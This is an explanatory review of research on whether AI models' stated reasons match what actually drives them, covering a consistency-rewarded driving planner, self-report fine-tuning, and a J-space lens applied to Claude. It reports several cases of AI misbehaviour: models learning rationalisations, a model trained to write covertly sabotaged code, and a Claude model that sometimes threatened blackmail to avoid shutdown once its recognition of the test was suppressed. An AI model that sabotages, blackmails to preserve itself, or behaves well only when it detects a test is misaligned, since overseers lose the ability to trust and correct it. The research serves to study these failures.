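If an agent writes its own reasons, training can at least require those reasons to match its actions. Before trying this, Foutter and colleagues checked whether ordinary reinforcement learning already improves reasons along with actions. They compared versions of Alpamayo from before and after reinforcement learning. Alpamayo is a driving model that writes its reasoning before it plans a path. For 200 driving samples, an annotator judged whether the two versions' reasoning differed and whether each version's reasoning fitted the scene. The researchers then compared both planned paths with an expert driver's.

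Reinforcement learning often improved the path even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. The path improved most reliably when the annotator preferred the new reasoning, but some of the subgroups were small, and the researchers call the connection between reasoning and path weak and inconclusive.

Next, they trained a driving planner of their own to write in fixed stages. It describes the scene, justifies a move, names the manoeuvre and then outputs a path. If a fallen tree blocks the lane, for example, the planner might write that the next lane is clear, that it should go around the tree, and that it will change lanes. The researchers check five pairs:

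- the camera image and the description
- the description and the justification
- the justification and the manoeuvre
- the manoeuvre and the path
- the justification and the path

Each check gives 1 if the pair is consistent and 0 if not. Multiplying the five results gives 1 only if every pair passes.

Foutter and colleagues prove that a causally faithful planner must pass all five tests. In their strict definition, the justification depends only on the description, the manoeuvre only on the justification, and the path only on the manoeuvre, so the image can affect the path only through the text. Each stage then follows from those before it, and a perfect judge will find no contradiction. A planner that writes "change lanes" and then plans a path straight ahead therefore cannot be faithful in this sense.

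The proof assumes that when one stage produces the next, it follows the ordinary meaning of the words. A planner could turn left because it had written "turn right". Its text would control its path, but the planner would fail the check. This doesn't matter if faithfulness also requires the action to change in the way the stated reason implies.

A planner can pass all five checks without being faithful. One part of the network might detect a tree and plan a path around it, while another detects the same tree and generates a sensible account of a lane change. The account would always match the path, yet the path would stay the same if someone replaced "change lanes" with "keep to this lane". Only an intervention on the text, as in the formula with the do operator, could reveal this.

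Interventions are hard to use as a training target, so the researchers rewarded consistency instead. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro label examples as consistent or inconsistent and trained a smaller model, Pinocchio, to reproduce the labels. Pinocchio estimates the probability that each of five pairs is consistent, and the reward included the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. A single contradiction therefore lowers the reward sharply. If Pinocchio gives every pair a 90% chance of being consistent, the sum is 5 × log(0.9), or about −0.53. If it gives one of them only 10%, the sum falls to about −2.72.

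A planner can remove a contradiction between its path and its stated reasons by changing either one to fit the other. The consistency term rewards both changes equally, but if the planner changes its reasons, training has produced a better rationalisation.

The researchers trained several versions of the planner with GRPO on about 100,000 driving scenarios from the United States. The table gives their results on about 20,000 scenarios from Germany. The error is the average distance between the planned path and the expert's, and Gemini judged the consistency.

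| What the training rewarded | Path error | Consistent answers |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 6.12 | 27.7% |
| An accurate path | 4.17 | 43.4% |
| Reasons that predict the final answer | 5.55 | 25.0% |
| Reasons tested by swapping in others | 4.20 | 43.9% |
| Reasons that match an expert's, according to a judge | 4.28 | 57.5% |
| An accurate path and Pinocchio's approval | 4.32 | 61.4% |

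The new method raised consistency about 4 percentage points more than rewarding agreement with an expert's reasons, and 18 points more than rewarding the path alone. On new scenarios from the United States, its advantage over rewarding agreement with the expert was only 2.4 points. Rewarding the path alone also raised consistency, by almost 16 points, so training on outcomes does not always make reasons worse. Rewarding reasons that predict the answer, which resembles Yang and colleagues' target, did not help here.

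Gemini both supplied the labels for Pinocchio and judged the trained planners, so the planners may have improved partly by learning what Gemini accepts. In a check on 100 examples, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators on 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair. This supports the labels, but the planners may still have learned to write text that Gemini and Pinocchio both overrate. The consistency score also doesn't measure how much influence the reasons have, so it can't show whether swapping them during training increased that influence.

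In a further test, the researchers used Gemini to add hazards, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, to 66 images. They then checked how often each planner both responded to the hazard and gave it as the reason. The planner trained with Pinocchio did so in five scenes (7.6%) and Alpamayo in three (4.6%). The first rate is about 1.6 times the second, but the difference is only two scenes.

The same planner's path responded appropriately in 31.8% of scenes, or 21 of the 66. In about 16 of those 21, therefore, its reasons did not correctly account for what it did. Even after training for consistency, the path seems to have often depended on the image in ways the text did not report. (None of the planners had seen AI-generated images in training, which may have made all of them less reliable.)

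### Reports that researchers can check

A more direct approach is to give a model a motive that researchers know exactly and ask the model to report it. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in *Self-Interpretability*. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, rather than reinforcement learning.

The examples were choices by 100 fictional characters. Macbeth, for instance, was always choosing between two flats that differed in five ways, such as ceiling height and natural light. The researchers gave each character five random weights between −100 and 100, and the character always chose the option with the higher total:

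total = Σ wᵢ · xᵢ

Here xᵢ is an option's score on one feature and wᵢ is the character's weight for that feature. Suppose Macbeth has a weight of 70 for light and −40 for high ceilings, and the flats are otherwise equal. A flat that scores 0.9 for light and 0.8 for ceiling height totals 63 − 32 = 31. A darker flat with lower ceilings, scoring 0.6 and 0.1, totals 42 − 4 = 38, so Macbeth picks it. The models received 50 choices per character but not the weights.

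The researchers estimated the weights each model used from 50 new choices per character. In separate conversations, they asked each model how heavily it weighted each feature. The model could not see its earlier choices, and because the weights were random, it could not guess them from common sense. The researchers then trained the models on accurate reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The table shows the correlation between reported and actual weights, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

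| Model and preferences | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, guessing the new preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After also training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Preferences nobody had trained, before report training | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Preferences nobody had trained, after report training | 0.71 | 0.70 |

A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, and 0.74 means about 55%. So the untrained reports contained some information about what drove the choices but missed most of it. The researchers note that the highest correlation found in people is about 0.80.

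The results in the last two rows matter most in practice, because engineers usually want to know about motives that nobody planted. They are also the easiest to explain without self-knowledge. When a model uses its own idea of what Jean Valjean would want in a cereal, it may be able to guess the weights from common sense. Comparing the model's reports with another model's guesses would show how much common sense contributes.

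Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspect. Learning to choose dark flats for Macbeth may also have taught a model to describe him as someone who likes them, without the description being based on the process that makes the choice. This may not matter to someone who only wants to predict the choices. But the description could later stop matching the choices if further training changed only one of them.

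The same question applies to self-descriptions that models were not trained to give. Betley and colleagues (2025), whose work Plunkett and colleagues build on, fine-tuned models on examples of risky or cautious choices. The models then described themselves as risk-seeking or risk-averse, although nothing in the conversation hinted at these tendencies. This is encouraging because it suggests that models can describe tendencies they learned from examples alone. But "risk-seeking" is a broad description, and an engineer could not use it to predict which risks the model would take.

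*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's accounts of itself with other models' accounts of it. In one task, a model answered a multiple-choice question that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A". The researchers removed the hint to see whether the answer changed. They then trained an explainer, again by supervised fine-tuning, to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer and what the new answer would be.

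After training, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B got both parts right 83.4% of the time when it explained itself. A Llama model of the same size, trained on the same task, got both right 58.1% of the time. Without training, Qwen's figure was 8.9%. It predicted that a hint would change the answer in 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had arranged for the answer to change in about half. Training can therefore teach a model that almost never reported a hint's influence to predict that influence quite accurately.

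In a second task, the researchers gave the model a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of" and replaced some of its internal activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer had to predict whether the answer would change from "France" and, if so, to what. Qwen scored 64.0% on itself, Llama 54.1%, and untrained Qwen 5.0%. Both tasks check the explanation against an intervention, so their scores are much better evidence of faithfulness than a judge's approval.

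Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own workings. The results of a third task suggest that this access depends on how similar the explaining model is to the model being explained. The task was to describe what kind of text activates a feature inside Llama-3.1-8B. That model scored 76.2 out of 100 on its own features, which was not significantly different from the 77.0 scored by its predecessor, Llama-3-8B. A much larger Llama model scored only 63.9, but its score rose to 74.1 when the researchers first trained a layer to translate the smaller model's activations into the larger model's format.

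This method is also not quite self-report, because the researchers keep the original model fixed and train a copy to explain it, which makes the copy a different model. If the original continued to learn, the copy would describe an outdated policy until someone repeated the tests and retrained it. Li and colleagues also warn that engineers should check such explanations with other techniques when the stakes are high.

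### Which internal states a model can put into words

Even perfect training could not make a model report information that its network cannot put into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) try to identify which part of a network's activity the model can report. They studied Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5.

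Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect what the model writes later. The researchers average this effect over a thousand prompts:

J = E[∂h_final / ∂h]

Here h is the list of activations at the chosen layer, h_final is the list at the last layer for the same or a later word, and E is the average. Multiplying new activations by J and applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those the activations tend to make the model write at some point, even if not now. The researchers call the patterns behind these words the J-space.

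In one test, Claude had to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When the researchers replaced the soccer pattern with an equally strong rugby pattern, Claude answered "Rugby". They repeated this for 14 categories, including countries and animals. The replacement concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

The researchers then split Claude's internal representation of a concept into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The J-space part accounted for about 6% to 7% of the representation's variance. Swapping that part for another concept's moved the new concept into the top five answers in 59% of trials, while an equally strong swap of the rest did so in 5%. Most of Claude's representation of a concept therefore has very little effect on what it reports.

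An introspection test gave similar results. The researchers told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it noticed. When they added the pattern for "lightning" while Claude was reading the question, it named lightning, and across many concepts it named the right one in most trials. But the researchers had begun Claude's answer for it with a claim that it had detected something. When they used the same opening without implanting a pattern, Claude's most likely answer was "elephant". The test therefore shows that Claude can often identify an implanted concept, but it doesn't show that Claude can tell whether one is present.

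*A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment that shows what such reports can miss. Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. Claude then answered "French" when asked to name the language, but wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Its report and its behaviour depended on different internal representations of the same fact.

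A learned habit, such as the robot's avoidance of the north aisle, could work like Claude's fluency in Spanish. If so, the robot might turn south without being able to report why. Training it to be honest would not help, because the part of the network behind the habit could not influence what the robot says. Multi-step reasoning is more accessible to report. When the researchers removed the J-space, Claude's success at such reasoning dropped to almost zero, though it still spoke fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

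The lens can also reveal things that a model could report but does not. Researchers trained one Claude model to write subtly sabotaged code. Its answers to ordinary requests were unremarkable, but at the start of those answers its J-space contained "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a staged scenario in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It never did so, but its J-space contained "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed these and related patterns, it sometimes threatened blackmail, so its good behaviour had apparently depended in part on recognising the test.

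The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and a word like "fraud" can suggest several different motives. Its designers also defined the J-space by its effect on words, which guaranteed some connection with verbal report. The swaps provide stronger evidence, because they changed answers that depended on the concept but didn't name it. In one swap, replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the number of legs Claude gave from 8 to 6. Anthropic says Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

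All of these Claude models had been through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The researchers compared a model from before this stage with one from after it, but this does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

### When training on words changes conduct

If models reason with representations of things they might say, then training what they say could change how they act. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by training a model only to respond with ethical principles if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. The model became less dishonest in the tasks themselves, even when nobody interrupted it. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in its J-space, and removing the patterns for those words mostly reversed the improvement.

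This is the best evidence here that a model's words and behavior can share a cause. But both changed at once, and the model wasn't tested on whether it could report its earlier, less honest motives. For example, a robot trained to write "I keep off wet floors" might start to avoid water. Its statement would then be true because the training had changed the robot, regardless of what drove it before.

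Training a model on what it says can also have the opposite effect. Penalising it for stating a bad intention can remove the statement without changing the conduct. Plunkett and colleagues note that many researchers consider it unsafe to train the most advanced models directly on their chain of thought, because doing so could encourage deception. Developers can reduce the pressure on a model's reasoning by hiding it from whatever grades the output. Rewarding consistency increases that pressure, because the critic reads every stated reason and the planner learns which ones the critic accepts.

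Training on known answers avoids part of this problem, because leaving out a true motive counts as a mistake. But it works only for motives that researchers can already measure, and Plunkett and colleagues tested it only on preferences between options. A harder test would use reinforcement learning to give many robots different known habits and train half of them to report theirs accurately. Some of the remaining robots would first be penalised in training for any mention of their habit. Researchers would then ask all the remaining robots what drives them, and check whether each one reports its habit and whether it still has it.
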